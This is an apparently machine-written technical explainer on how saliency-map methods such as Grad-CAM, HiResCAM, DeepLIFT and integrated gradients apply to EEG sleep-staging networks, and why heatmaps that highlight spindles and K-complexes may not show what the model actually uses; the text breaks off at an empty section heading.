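# Saliency maps for EEG classifiers: what highlighted spindles and K-complexes show about the model

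## Sleep EEG, its classifiers and the question a heatmap is meant to answer

A saliency map is a heatmap that assigns each part of an input a score for its importance to a model's output. Researchers often publish these maps alongside accuracy figures for neural networks that classify electroencephalograms (EEG), which are recordings of the brain's electrical activity from the scalp. Much of this work concerns sleep staging, where a network receives 30 seconds of signal and returns one of five stages. For the stage called N2, the maps often peak on sleep spindles and K-complexes, two brief waveforms that human scorers look for, and researchers commonly take this match as a sign that the network reasons as a scorer does. That inference holds only if the spindle or K-complex affected the network's output, which a heatmap does not obviously establish.

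### The recording and its waveforms

An EEG channel records the voltage difference between two electrodes, a hundred or more times a second. *Interpretable and Robust AI in EEG Systems* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) lists fine time resolution among EEG's strengths, and poor spatial resolution and sensitivity to muscle activity among its weaknesses. For an overnight sleep study, a technician adds electrodes near the eyes and on the chin, because eye movements and muscle tone help to distinguish sleep stages. The American Academy of Sleep Medicine (AASM) publishes the standard rules for scoring these stages. *Technical notes for digital polysomnography recording in sleep medicine practice* (Tripathi, 2008) describes the 2007 edition, which recommends recording EEG from at least the front, centre and back of the head.

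A scorer divides the night into 30-second epochs and labels each one Wake, N1, N2, N3 or REM (rapid eye movement sleep). These are different from epochs in machine learning, which are passes through the training data. Sleep epochs last 30 seconds because one sheet of the old paper chart recordings held that much (Follin, Christensen and colleagues, *Optimizing automated sleep stage scoring of 5-s mini-epochs*, 2025). An eight-hour night has 960 epochs, and a person typically needs one to three hours to score it (Hardarson, Popov and colleagues, *Staging by the Book*, 2026).

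Scorers work largely by recognising a small set of waveforms. Four of them matter most in the EEG itself, and Tripathi gives these definitions:

| Waveform | Frequency | Duration and shape | Largest over | Stage it marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha rhythm | 8–13 Hz | Trains of smooth, regular waves, clearest with the eyes closed | Back of the head | Wake |
| Sleep spindle | 11–16 Hz, mostly 12–14 | A distinct burst of at least 0.5 s | Centre | N2 |
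| K-complex | A single slow wave | A sharp negative wave followed at once by a positive one, at least 0.5 s in all | Front | N2 |
| Delta (slow) wave | 0.5–2 Hz | More than 75 microvolts from peak to trough | Front | N3 |

The spindle is named for its outline, which swells and then narrows. The textbook *Sleep Disorders Medicine* (2023) gives its usual length as 0.5 to 1.5 seconds. *Episodic events in sleep*, the scoring manual of the Sleep Heart Health Study, gives a practical test: one should be able to count six or seven separate waves in half a second. It also gives a rate for adults of about three to eight spindles a minute in stage 2, the older name for N2. At that rate, an average 30-second N2 epoch contains 1.5 to 4 spindles, which together last a few seconds.

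These waveforms overlap more than a table suggests. Alpha reaches 13 Hz and spindles start at 11, so a filter tuned to 12 Hz responds to both. K-complexes contain much the same slow frequencies as delta waves, and experts tell the two apart by length, as Horie, Ota and colleagues point out in *Automated sleep stage scoring employing a reasoning mechanism* (2022). A K-complex also sometimes occurs with a spindle, and a heatmap that highlights both doesn't show which of them mattered, if either did.

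### How a scorer gets from waveforms to a stage

A spindle does not always make its epoch N2. Under the AASM rules, a scorer begins N2 at a given epoch if a spindle, or a K-complex without an accompanying arousal (a brief shift of the EEG towards wakefulness), occurs in that epoch's first half or in the second half of the epoch before it. A lone spindle at second 20 of an epoch therefore starts N2 in the next epoch. A heatmap that peaked on the spindle in its own epoch would look convincing, although the rules do not count that spindle as a reason to begin N2 there.

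Once N2 has begun, the scorer continues to label epochs with low-amplitude, mixed-frequency EEG as N2 even if they contain no spindles or K-complexes. N2 ends when the sleeper wakes, has an arousal, enters N3 or REM, or makes a large body movement followed by slow eye movements. After an arousal, the scorer goes back to N1 until a new spindle or K-complex appears. Many epochs are therefore labeled N2 because of a spindle or K-complex in an earlier epoch.

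N3 takes precedence over all of this. If slow waves fill at least 20% of an epoch, or six seconds, the label is N3, though spindles may well be present too. Scoring REM depends heavily on the eye and chin channels. In people who produce alpha, a scorer assigns N1 when low-amplitude activity, mostly at 4–7 Hz, replaces alpha for more than half the epoch. Sharp waves over the top of the head and slow, rolling eye movements may appear, but Horie and colleagues in effect describe N1 as the gap between the disappearance of alpha and the first spindle or K-complex. When the evidence for a stage is the absence of certain features, there is no obvious part of the signal for a heatmap to highlight.

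The manual has changed since 2007, but few of the changes affect N2. AASM's *Summary of Updates in Version 3* (2023) renames alpha "posterior dominant rhythm", adds tips for recognising slow waves, and lists no change to the N2 rules.

Hardarson and colleagues wrote the manual's rules as a computer program, which tests each epoch for N3, Wake, REM, N2 and N1 in that order, then makes a second pass for epochs whose label depends on their neighbours. On 49 test nights, the program matched the majority vote of ten human scorers in 60.5% of epochs, well below what neural networks achieve without being taught the manual. The rules may not explain the program's low agreement, because it had no K-complex detector, and when a reviewer checked a sample of epochs, every disagreement with the program coincided with a faulty waveform detection. Still, since networks agree with scorers more often than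 a program that explicitly follows the rules, high accuracy is poor evidence that a network follows them.

### How far scorers agree

Studies of scorer agreement usually report Cohen's kappa, or a version of it for more than two scorers. Kappa is (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement), so 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The figures below measure agreement on stage labels, not on where a spindle begins and ends.

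In *Multicentre sleep‐stage scoring agreement in the Sleep Revolution project* (Nikkonen, Somaskandhan and colleagues, 2023), ten scorers from seven centres labelled the same 50 nights, and all ten agreed on 48% of epochs. *Interrater reliability of sleep stage scoring* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2022) pooled earlier studies. Agreement can be much higher under favourable conditions, as in *Analysis of Interrater Reliability and Interpretive Discrepancies in Polysomnography Scoring* (Choi, Ha and colleagues, 2026), where three scorers, each with at least ten years' experience, trained together before scoring 30 nights from one hospital.

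| Kappa | Nikkonen and colleagues | Lee and colleagues | Choi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| All stages | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.93 |
| Wake | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.97 |
| N1 | 0.41 | 0.24 | 0.87 |
| N2 | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.93 |
| N3 | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.87 |
| REM | 0.86 | 0.69 | 0.93 |

The overall figure in the middle column is oddly higher than the figure for any single stage, probably because the figures come from different studies. Seven of the studies pooled in the review *Polysomnography in Transition* reported an overall kappa, and four others reported kappas by stage.

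In the largest exercise of this kind, reported in *The American Academy of Sleep Medicine inter-scorer reliability program*, Rosenberg and Van Hout (2013) found that more than 2,500 scorers chose the majority's label 82.6% of the time. The scorers had particular trouble with the first N2 epoch after N1, where a spindle or K-complex should matter most because there is no earlier N2 epoch to carry the label over from.

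Networks train on labels like these, and automatic scoring now reproduces them about as well as people do. In one of the datasets in *Scoring sleep with artificial intelligence enables quantification of sleep stage ambiguity*, human scorers agreed with one another at an average kappa of 0.62, and the automatic scorer agreed with the same people at 0.69.

### From 3,000 samples to five class scores

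At 100 samples a second, one channel of one epoch is a list of 3,000 voltages. A convolutional network, the usual kind for this task, begins by sliding short filters along the list. A filter is itself a list of numbers, say 50 of them, which covers half a second. At each position the network multiplies the filter's numbers by the voltages beneath them, adds up the products and a constant, and typically sets negative results to zero:

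y(t) = max(0, b + w₁x(t) + w₂x(t+1) + … + w₅₀x(t+49))

Here x is the signal, the w's are the filter's weights and b is the constant. A filter whose weights rise and fall 13 times a second outputs large values wherever the signal oscillates at the same rate, in a spindle or anywhere else. A feature map is the output of one filter over time, 2,951 values in this example.

A pooling step then shortens each feature map, for instance by keeping the largest of every ten values. Further filters combine the shortened maps, so they can respond to patterns such as "fast waves just after a slow one". The last part of the network reduces the result to five class scores, one for each sleep stage. To turn these into probabilities, the network raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their sum. Scores of −1 for Wake, 1 for N1, 3 for N2, 0 for N3 and 1 for REM give N2 a probability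 of 0.75.

The weights start out random. For each training epoch, the software compares the network's probabilities with the scorer's label, computes a penalty (usually minus the logarithm of the probability the network gave the correct stage) and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the penalty. The label is the only guidance, and nothing in the data marks where a spindle lies or that spindles exist. Filters that respond to spindles may well emerge, since spindles help to predict N2, but training favors any feature that predicts the label. A faint change in the background that runs through the whole epoch works just as well if it is reliable.

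The architecture also limits which rules a network could follow. Horie and colleagues' classifier, Sleep-CAM, computes a value for each stage at each moment and then averages over the epoch. The averaging discards timing, so a spindle at second 5 counts the same as one at second 25, and the network cannot apply the rule about halves of epochs. Sleep-CAM also receives one epoch at a time. If a scorer labelled an epoch N2 only because N2 was already under way, the network has to use something else in those 30 seconds to label it correctly. It still agreed with the experts' labels on 86.9% of epochs from 109 nights.

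Other networks receive long stretches of the night and can use context. Follin and colleagues retrained one of these, U-Sleep, to label five-second windows. Their human scorer had found no characteristic waveform in 43.9% of the N2 windows. On the N2 windows of the test recordings, U-Sleep did about equally well with and without one. Its F1 score, which combines the share of true N2 windows it found with the share of its N2 labels that were correct, was 0.81 with a spindle or K-complex and 0.83 without. Ten test recordings are too few to interpret that difference. The result shows that the network can recognise N2 in a window where a scorer finds no spindle or K-complex. U-Sleep may still use spindles, because one in a neighbouring window could have informed the label.

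### Use, plausibility and faithfulness

A model uses a waveform if changing that waveform, with the rest of the signal held fixed, would change the model's output. A model can use a waveform to different degrees. Deleting a spindle might lower the N2 score slightly or flip the label. This definition concerns only the model, not whether scorers rely on spindles or whether spindles are common in N2.

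A saliency map's plausibility is how closely it matches what a human expert would point to, and its faithfulness is how closely it matches what the model uses. An expert can judge plausibility just by looking at the map, but judging faithfulness requires some independent knowledge of what the model responds to.

The literature does not always distinguish between a heatmap that makes physiological sense and one that describes the model correctly. Zhou and colleagues take interpretability in EEG systems to mean that a model's inner workings "conform to physiological principles". Under that definition, a physiologically sensible heatmap comes close to being a good explanation by definition, whether or not it describes the model correctly.

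A network can classify an epoch as N2 while making almost no use of the spindle in it. In an invented example, N2 epochs in the training recordings carry slightly more 12–15 Hz activity than other epochs, between the spindles as well as during them. The network measures the amplitude of this activity in each of an epoch's 30 seconds, caps each reading at 5 microvolts, averages the readings and classifies the epoch as N2 if the average exceeds 3. An epoch with a steady 4 microvolts for 29 seconds and a one-second spindle of 20 averages (29 × 4 + 5) / 30, or 4.03, so the network classifies it as N2. If more of the same background replaces the spindle, the average is 4.00 and the classification is still N2. If the spindle stays but the background falls to 1 microvolt, the average drops to 1.13 and the network no longer classifies the epoch as N2. The classification depends almost entirely on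 the general level of 12–15 Hz activity.

Suppose a researcher colours each second by the amplitude the network measured before the cut. (Grad-CAM, a common method, can give much the same picture when applied to an early layer.) The second with the spindle scores 20 and every other second scores 4. A sleep technician sees that the map peaks on a textbook spindle in an N2 epoch and approves it. The map looks plausible, but it would be wrong to conclude from it that the spindle decided the label.

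A saliency map can also look wrong because it accurately describes a bad model. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a network that is meant to recognise imagined movements from brain activity but may instead respond to the electrical noise of small, involuntary muscle contractions. A map that highlighted this noise would look wrong to any physiologist, but it would correctly show what the network was responding to.

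## How saliency maps are computed on a raw EEG epoch

Most saliency maps for EEG networks start from a derivative. The derivative of a class score with respect to one voltage is the rate at which the score changes as that voltage changes. The methods differ mainly in where in the network they take the derivative and what they multiply it by. Because of these differences, one correct calculation can assign relevance to a spindle while another, on the same network and epoch, assigns it none.

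### The plain gradient map

Write S for the class score of N2 and x(t) for the voltage at sample t. The plain gradient map gives each sample the value

M(t) = |∂S/∂x(t)|

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) proposed this method for photographs in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*. They began with a linear model, where the score is a weighted sum of the inputs and the size of each weight shows how much its input matters. A linear function also approximates a nonlinear deep network near any given input, and the weights of that function are the derivatives of the network's score with respect to each input.

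Software finds all 3,000 derivatives in one backward pass through the network. Training uses the same procedure to adjust the weights, but here the weights stay fixed. When the 50-number filter described earlier gives an output above zero, the derivative of that output with respect to a voltage beneath the filter is the weight that multiplied the voltage. If the network set a negative result to zero, the derivative is zero. Most voltages lie beneath the filter at 50 of its positions, so for each of these voltages the software multiplies each of the 50 derivatives by the effect of the corresponding output on S, then adds the products.

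The result measures how sensitive the score S is to small changes in each sample, which can differ from how much that sample contributed to S. Doubling the height of a spindle can leave the derivatives unchanged, and a quiet stretch can be as salient as a spindle if adding a small oscillation there would raise S just as fast. The derivatives also alternate between positive and negative with the filter's weights, at about 13 cycles per second for a spindle filter. Taking the absolute value removes the sign, which shows which direction of change would favour N2.

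Simonyan and colleagues used the class score instead of the class probability, which can rise merely because the scores of other classes fall. Later methods mostly do the same, but this has a drawback for sleep staging. The label depends on the differences between the five stage scores, so a waveform that adds 1 to all of them doesn't change the label, yet the maps for all five stages could highlight it. Spindles, for example, occur in both N2 and N3, and a spindle might well raise both scores.

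Plain gradient maps are also noisy. Draelos and Carin (2020) compare these maps to white noise and say that in practice they fail to distinguish between classes, in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*. Class activation mapping and Grad-CAM avoid much of the noise by working near the end of the network, where there are fewer positions and each summarises a longer stretch of signal.

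### CAM and Grad-CAM

Class activation mapping, or CAM, needs a network with a particular ending. The last convolutional layer produces feature maps A₁, A₂ and so on, each with T positions in time. The network averages each feature map over time, multiplies each average by a weight and adds up the results. Leaving out a constant,

S = Σₖ wₖ × (1/T) Σₜ Aₖ(t)

The order of the two sums makes no difference, so S is also the average over time of

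M(t) = Σₖ wₖAₖ(t)

M is the class activation map (CAM), and its values average exactly to the class score. *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2015) showed that a network could use such a map to find objects in photographs after training only on labels for whole images, much as a sleep-staging network trains on labels for whole epochs. The network's localization error was 37.1%, compared with 34.2% for an older network trained with object locations. This result helps explain why researchers expect a map for N2 to highlight spindles.

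Horie and colleagues' Sleep-CAM has the required ending, but many sleep-staging networks don't. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues had to replace the final layers of existing networks and retrain them, which in most cases cost one or two percentage points of accuracy. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, removed the need for this by putting an average gradient in place of the weight:

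αₖ = (1/T) Σₜ ∂S/∂Aₖ(t)

L(t) = max(0, Σₖ αₖAₖ(t))

*Transparency in Sleep Staging* (Sharma, Maiti and colleagues, 2023) uses the same formulas for EEG, with one time axis in place of an image's height and width. The software runs an epoch through the network and stores the feature maps of the chosen layer. It then computes the derivatives of S with respect to those maps, averages them over time for each map, and adds the maps together, weighted by these averages. Finally, it sets negative values to zero and stretches the result to the length of the epoch.

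Suppose a layer has two feature maps over six time positions. A₁ responds to spindles, and A₂ responds to slow waves, which lower the N2 score. The network computes that score by averaging each map over time, multiplying the averages by +2 and −0.5, and adding the results. Each position has a weight of 1/6 in its map's average, so the gradient of the score at every position is 2/6 = 1/3 for A₁ and −0.5/6 = −1/12 for A₂.

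| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A₁ | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| A₂ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| A₁/3 − A₂/12 | −0.08 | −0.08 | 1.25 | 1.25 | −0.42 | −0.08 |
| Grad-CAM map | 0 | 0 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 0 | 0 |

The two averages are 4/3 and 5/3, so S is 2 × 4/3 − 0.5 × 5/3, or 1.83, which is also the sum of the values in the third row. The last row no longer shows the evidence against N2 at position 5. The network does use the slow wave there, since S would rise to 2.17 if the wave shrank and A₂ fell from 5 to 1. But the map shows zero at position 5, just as it does at the quiet positions around it.

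### When averaging the gradient goes wrong

In that example every position had the same gradient, so averaging lost no information. Now suppose a network has learned something like the AASM rule about which half of an epoch a spindle falls in. Its next layer weights a spindle feature by +1 at positions 1 to 3 and by −1 at positions 4 to 6. With a spindle at position 2, the feature map is [0, 4, 0, 0, 0, 0] and S is 4. S is 0 without the spindle and −4 with the spindle at position 5. The score depends entirely on this feature, but the average gradient is (1 + 1 + 1 − 1 − 1 − 1)/6, which is zero, so the Grad-CAM map is blank.

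Partial cancellation is arguably worse, because the map then looks normal. If the second half has a weight of −0.5, the average gradient is 0.25. A spindle of strength 4 at position 5 now lowers S by 2, but its value on the map is 0.25 × 4 = +1. This is the highest value in the epoch, so a reader would take the spindle for the main evidence for N2.

Draelos and Carin identified this flaw. Grad-CAM multiplies each feature map by a single number, so the feature map keeps its own shape, or turns upside down, whatever the network does with it later. Their alternative, HiResCAM, multiplies position by position before it adds anything up:

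H(t) = Σₖ ∂S/∂Aₖ(t) × Aₖ(t)

This gives 4 at position 2 in the blank example and −2 at position 5 in the misleading one. Draelos and Carin prove that when a single fully connected layer follows the last convolutional layer, each value is exactly what its position adds to the score. The proof doesn't cover networks with more complex endings. All three methods produce the same map, apart from its scale, when the network has the ending that CAM requires, so Sleep-CAM doesn't have this problem.

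Some networks use global max pooling, which keeps the largest value of each feature map instead of the average. The original encoder of SleepXAI, a sleep-staging network often explained with Grad-CAM, ends with this step. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues point out that only the strongest position then affects the score. If an epoch contains two spindles, a feature map might be [3, 0, 0, 4, 0, 0]. With a weight of 1, the score S is 4, and removing the smaller spindle changes nothing. Removing the larger one lowers S only to 3, because the smaller one is then the maximum. The gradient is 1 at position 4 and zero elsewhere, but Grad-CAM averages it to 1/6 and applies that to the whole feature map. The smaller spindle is therefore highlighted three-quarters as brightly as the larger, even though the score does not depend on it while the larger is present.

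### Saturation

At the input itself, the simplest way to turn sensitivity into something like contribution is to multiply the gradient by the signal:

G(t) = x(t) × ∂S/∂x(t)

Multiplying the gradient at each sample by the sample's voltage gives exactly what that sample adds to the score in a linear model. In a deep network, the product estimates how much the score would drop if that sample were zero, as *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) explains. The map is awkward to read for brain waves because the product is zero whenever the voltage crosses zero, which happens 26 times a second in a 13 Hz spindle. An analyst has to smooth the map before the spindle looks like one object.

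Multiplying the gradient by the signal still gives zero when the gradient is zero. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the function f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, even though x alone raised f from 0 to 1. This is called saturation, and it can happen in a network simply because the evidence for a sleep stage is strong.

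*Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) describes a case in which the output is the sum of two inputs, capped at 1. If an epoch contains two spindles and either is enough to bring the output to its cap, the gradient for each is zero, and deleting either one leaves the output unchanged. Testing the spindles one at a time would therefore make both look unused, although deleting both would reduce the output to zero.

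DeepLIFT avoids the saturation problem by comparing the epoch with a baseline (which the paper calls a reference), an input that stands for the absence of anything interesting. The software runs both through the network and records the difference in each unit's value. DeepLIFT's "Rescale" rule then replaces the slope of a nonlinear step, which a plain gradient would use, with the change in the step's output divided by the change in its input. In the two-spindle case with a silent baseline, the sum rises by 2 and the output by 1, so the ratio is 1/2 and each spindle receives half the credit. The contributions always add up to the difference between the epoch's score and the baseline's score.

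DeepLIFT also avoids sudden jumps in attribution. Suppose a unit outputs zero until its input passes 10. Just above 10, the input's attribution under gradient times input jumps from zero to slightly more than 10, and the unit's bias gets −10. Under DeepLIFT, the input's attribution starts at zero and grows with the output.

Integrated gradients, the method of Sundararajan and colleagues, moves from the baseline x′ to the epoch in small steps and collects gradients along the way:

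IG(t) = (x(t) − x′(t)) × ∫₀¹ ∂S/∂x(t) da, with the derivative taken at x′ + a(x − x′)

In practice, the software mixes the baseline and the epoch in proportions that change step by step, computes the gradient for each mixture, averages the gradients and multiplies the average by the difference between epoch and baseline. Because the path starts at the baseline, it passes through the region where the score was still rising. Sundararajan and colleagues used between 20 and 300 steps. The resulting values add up to S(x) − S(x′), so an analyst can check the calculation by comparing their sum with that difference.

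Sundararajan and colleagues object that DeepLIFT can give different maps for two networks with the same output for every input, because its ratios do not combine from layer to layer as derivatives do. Integrated gradients depends only on the function the network computes.

Software and papers do not always follow the original definitions. In *Towards Explainable Sleep Stage Classification using Single-Channel Electroencephalogram*, Sandhu, Koenig and colleagues (2026) rebuilt SleepXAI and computed five kinds of map on it. Their DeepLIFT formula multiplies the input's difference from the baseline by the average of the gradients at those two points. This partly handles saturation, but it is not the Rescale rule, and its values need not add up to the difference in scores.

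The network invented earlier, which averages 30 amplitude readings capped at 5 microvolts and hardly uses spindles, makes it possible to compare the methods. For the same epoch, with a one-second spindle at 20 microvolts and the rest at 4, treating the readings before the cap as the input gives these values:

| Method | Spindle second | Each other second | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0 | 0.033 | – |
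| Gradient × input | 0 | 0.133 | 3.87 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.644 | 0.129 | 4.38 |
| DeepLIFT (Rescale) or integrated gradients, baseline of 0 microvolts | 0.167 | 0.133 | 4.03 |
| DeepLIFT (Rescale) or integrated gradients, baseline of 4 microvolts | 0.033 | 0 | 0.033 |

The spindle is invisible in the first two rows, five times as bright as its surroundings in the third, slightly brighter than them in the fourth, and the only thing on the map in the fifth. All of these maps are calculated correctly. The last row matches the test for use most closely, since the average falls by 0.033 when ordinary background replaces the spindle. But if an analyst rescales that map so that its peak is 1, the published figure will show a bright spindle on a blank background, with no sign that the spindle accounts for less than 1% of the score.

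Integrated gradients can also miss a waveform that the network's output depends on. Sundararajan and colleagues consider a function that returns the smaller of two inputs. If a K-complex has strength 1 and a spindle has strength 3, the output is 1, and with a zero baseline the K-complex gets all the credit. The spindle gets none, even though deleting it would reduce the output to zero. Another method, the Shapley value, averages over every order of adding the inputs and splits the credit equally. Sundararajan and colleagues consider it "somewhat subjective" to prefer one answer to the other, but the spindle's zero is clearly misleading if the question is whether the network uses the spindle.

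### Choosing a baseline for EEG

*Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (2023), which describes software for these methods, says that DeepLIFT's only crucial settings are the baseline and the rule for nonlinear steps. For photographs the usual baseline is a black image, and Sundararajan and colleagues recommend checking that the network gives it a score near zero. For EEG it is usually a row of zeros, which is less like a black image than it seems. Before training, Sandhu and colleagues subtract each sleeper's average voltage and divide by the standard deviation of that person's Wake EEG. Zero then represents the sleeper's average level, as they point out, rather than the absence of a signal. Elsewhere in the paper, however, they justify the baseline by saying that a flat signal represents an absence of neural activity.

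A healthy sleeper doesn't produce 30 seconds of flat EEG, so the network has probably seen nothing like it in training, and its scores for a flat epoch depend largely on constants it learned for other purposes. These scores affect the map because integrated gradients distributes the difference between the real epoch's score and the flat line's. If the N2 score is 3 for the real epoch and 2 for the flat line, the values in the map add up to 1. If the flat line scores 3.5, they add up to −0.5, and the map on balance shows why the network gives the epoch a lower N2 score than a flat line.

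The path from the baseline to the epoch also affects the map. With a baseline of zero, each step is the same epoch at a lower amplitude. A slow wave of 100 microvolts passes through 50, which is below the 75 that the AASM rules require. The map therefore reflects amplitude, which makes some sense for N3, where amplitude is part of the definition. For N2, a more useful baseline might be the same epoch with ordinary background in place of the spindle, but someone has to define ordinary background.

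Kawai, Tachikawa and colleagues (2022), in *Compensated Integrated Gradients for Reliable Explanation of Electroencephalogram Signal Classification*, tested the zero baseline on a network that stages sleep from two EEG channels and one eye channel. They compared integrated gradients with sampled Shapley values, which they treated as the ground truth. The rank correlation between the two was 0.925 for N3, 0.665 for REM, 0.655 for N2, 0.326 for Wake and 0.180 for N1. They then computed the discrepancy on ten examples and added it to the results for all the others, which raised the correlation for N2 to 0.970. The method mainly measures how much each electrode contributes, so these results are less informative about timing within an epoch. They still show that a conventional baseline can work well for one stage and badly for another in the same network.

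An analyst can avoid relying on one artificial baseline by averaging over many real ones. According to *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022), the map's values then add up to the difference between the epoch's score and the average score of the baselines. Sandhu and colleagues do this with SHAP GradientExplainer, using 20 background epochs from the same sleeper. The choice of background epochs changes what the map means. If they are N1 epochs, the map shows what separates this epoch from N1, while a background drawn mostly from N2 would cancel much of what is typical of N2. Shrikumar and colleagues took a related approach to DNA, averaging over shuffled copies of each sequence. An equivalent baseline for EEG would keep the epoch's mix of frequencies but spread the spindle's energy over the full 30 seconds.

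*Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) replaces the straight line between baseline and epoch with other paths. The values still add up to the same total, but each sample's share changes, and someone still has to choose the baseline.

### How precisely a map can locate a waveform

Grad-CAM maps have fewer positions than the signal has samples. In SleepXAI, for example, the encoder has three blocks of convolutional layers, with 128, 64 and 32 filters. Each filter is 10 steps long, and a pooling step after each block halves the length of the feature maps. Sandhu and colleagues take the Grad-CAM map from the final convolutional layer, where it has 718 positions, and stretch it to 3,000 samples.

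Two convolutional layers in each block, with no padding at the ends of the signal, give the figure of 718. A filter of length 10 shortens its input by 9, so the first two layers reduce 3,000 samples to 2,982, and pooling halves this to 1,491. Two more layers give 1,473, pooling gives 736, and the last two layers give 718. Neighbouring positions are four samples (0.04 seconds) apart, which makes the map look very precise.

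Each position, however, depends on many more than four samples. Its receptive field is the stretch of signal that can affect its value. The first two layers cover 19 samples, and pooling extends this to 20. Each step in the second block spans two samples, so the field grows to 56 samples, then to 58 with pooling. Each step in the third block spans four samples, which brings the field to 130 samples, or 1.3 seconds. Two neighbouring positions share 126 of these samples.

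Each position in the map covers 1.3 seconds of signal, which can include both a K-complex and the start of the spindle that follows it. A bright spot there does not show which of the two raised the value. Stretching the map adds no detail, because it only interpolates smoothly between values computed from overlapping segments of signal.

Stretching can also put the highlight in the wrong place. The first position depends on samples 1 to 130, which are centred near sample 65. If the software spreads the 718 positions evenly over the epoch, it puts the first at the start, about 0.6 seconds too early, and the last about 0.6 seconds too late. The error shrinks towards the middle of the epoch, but at second 5 it is still about 0.4 seconds, nearly the length of a short spindle. Padding the signal inside the network would largely prevent this.

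Networks with more pooling produce coarser maps. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues removed several layers from their image networks to get a finer grid, and found that this located objects more accurately. Plain gradients, DeepLIFT and integrated gradients give a value for every sample, so their maps don't have to be stretched to the length of the epoch. Sandhu and colleagues acknowledge that this difference makes it hard to compare Grad-CAM fairly with the other methods, because it could score worse merely for being coarse.

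### The analyst's choices

Grad-CAM works on any convolutional layer. Selvaraju and colleagues recommend the last one, as the best compromise between detail and meaning, and found that earlier layers were worse at telling classes apart. Earlier layers have the advantage of looking more like the recording. Göktepe-Kavis, Aellen and colleagues (2025), in *What does my network learn?*, trained two networks, EEGNet and ResNet18, to tell from EEG which of three pictures a person was looking at. They then correlated Grad-CAM maps from different layers with the size of the EEG response:

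| Layer | EEGNet | ResNet18 |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| Middle | 0.00 | 0.53 |
| Late | 0.00 | 0.48 |

The zeros for EEGNet probably occur because its second layer merges the electrodes, so later maps can't differ between them. A single-channel sleep network doesn't have this problem, so the decline in ResNet18 is more relevant. ResNet18's layers after the tenth also had gradients of zero, so Grad-CAM could not produce a map from them. Göktepe-Kavis and colleagues call the correlation an "interpretability score" and suggest early layers for maps that make neuroscientific sense, but they accept that the match is partly expected because an early layer is close to the input. This is a serious caveat for someone asking what the network uses. An early feature map can closely follow the shape of a spindle even if the later layers don't use it, and the analyst can make a map more plausible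 by choosing a different layer without changing the model.

Layers differ in scale, so an analyst who averages the maps of several layers normally has to rescale each map first. After rescaling, a layer with faint, almost uniform activity counts as much as one with a strong peak.

Analysts usually rescale the final map so that its values in each epoch run from 0 to 1. Any epoch with a positive value then has a bright spot, whether the original peak was 1.25 or 0.0125. The colours no longer show how strong the evidence was, and equally bright spindles in two epochs may differ a hundredfold in how much they added to the score. Using one scale for all epochs, or printing the unscaled values beside each map, would preserve this difference.

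Dropping negative values made sense for photographs, where Selvaraju and colleagues wanted to locate an object and reasoned that negative regions probably belonged to something else in the picture. Their maps located objects less well without this step. A sleep epoch is different because the whole epoch has one label, and evidence for several stages can overlap in time. An arousal or a run of slow waves may be why an epoch only just counts as N2, and a map without negative values would not show that evidence.

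SleepXAI uses the SELU activation function, so its feature values can be negative. When a feature that counts against N2 has a negative value, multiplying it by its negative weight gives a positive result. The map can then highlight a stretch of signal with no distinctive waveform because something is missing there. This may accurately reflect the network's computation, but a reader who expects highlights to mark waveforms will probably mistake it for noise.

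A larger omission is that the map stops before the part of the network that makes the final decision. In SleepXAI, the encoder turns each epoch into 64 numbers. Two more convolutional layers then slide along a sequence of 100 epochs, each covering three at a time, so the scores for one epoch depend on five epochs. Finally, a conditional random field (CRF) adds a learned score for each change of stage and picks the sequence of labels with the highest total.

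Suppose one epoch scores 2.0 for N1 and 1.8 for N2, and both its neighbours are clearly N2. If the CRF adds 1 for staying in N2, −1 for moving from N2 to N1 and 0 for moving from N1 to N2, then N2 totals 1.8 + 1 + 1 = 3.8 and N1 totals 2.0 − 1 + 0 = 1.0. The final label is N2, although the scores before the CRF favoured N1. A map of the N2 score might still peak on something that resembles a spindle, even though the neighbouring epochs decided the label.

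Sandhu and colleagues compute all their maps before the CRF. They argue that only the encoder learns features from raw EEG, and that the CRF works only from the scores it receives. This justifies using the maps to explain those scores, but not the labels the CRF assigns. For healthy sleepers, they report 86.8% accuracy with the CRF and 84.8% with ordinary convolutional layers in its place. The F1 score for N1 rises from 0.48 to 0.63 with the CRF, so the maps seem to leave out the part of the model that matters most for the stage with the fewest distinctive waveforms.

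Sharma and colleagues' network uses a sequence of nine epochs to label the middle one. An encoder processes each epoch, and three Bi-LSTM recurrent layers then pass information forwards and backwards along the sequence. The Grad-CAM map comes from the encoder's last layer. If the analyst starts from the final class score, as their formula implies, the gradients pass back through the recurrent layers and carry some of those layers' influence. But a map of the middle epoch alone leaves out the other eight, including the earlier ones where a scorer would look for the spindle that started N2. The same backward pass can produce maps for all nine epochs, and showing them on a common scale would indicate how much of the evidence lay outside the middle epoch.

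## Example heatmaps in published sleep-staging papers

In most sleep-staging papers that use saliency maps, the authors choose a few epochs, draw the heatmap over the signal and point out that the bright parts cover a spindle, a K-complex or another waveform from the AASM rules. *AI Generalisation Gap In Comorbid Sleep Disorder Staging* (2026) gives the usual reasons for using the maps, which are to check whether a network responds to features such as spindles and alpha, and to help with debugging. The value of these examples depends on how the authors chose the epochs and who decided that the highlighted waveform was a spindle.

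### Early examples

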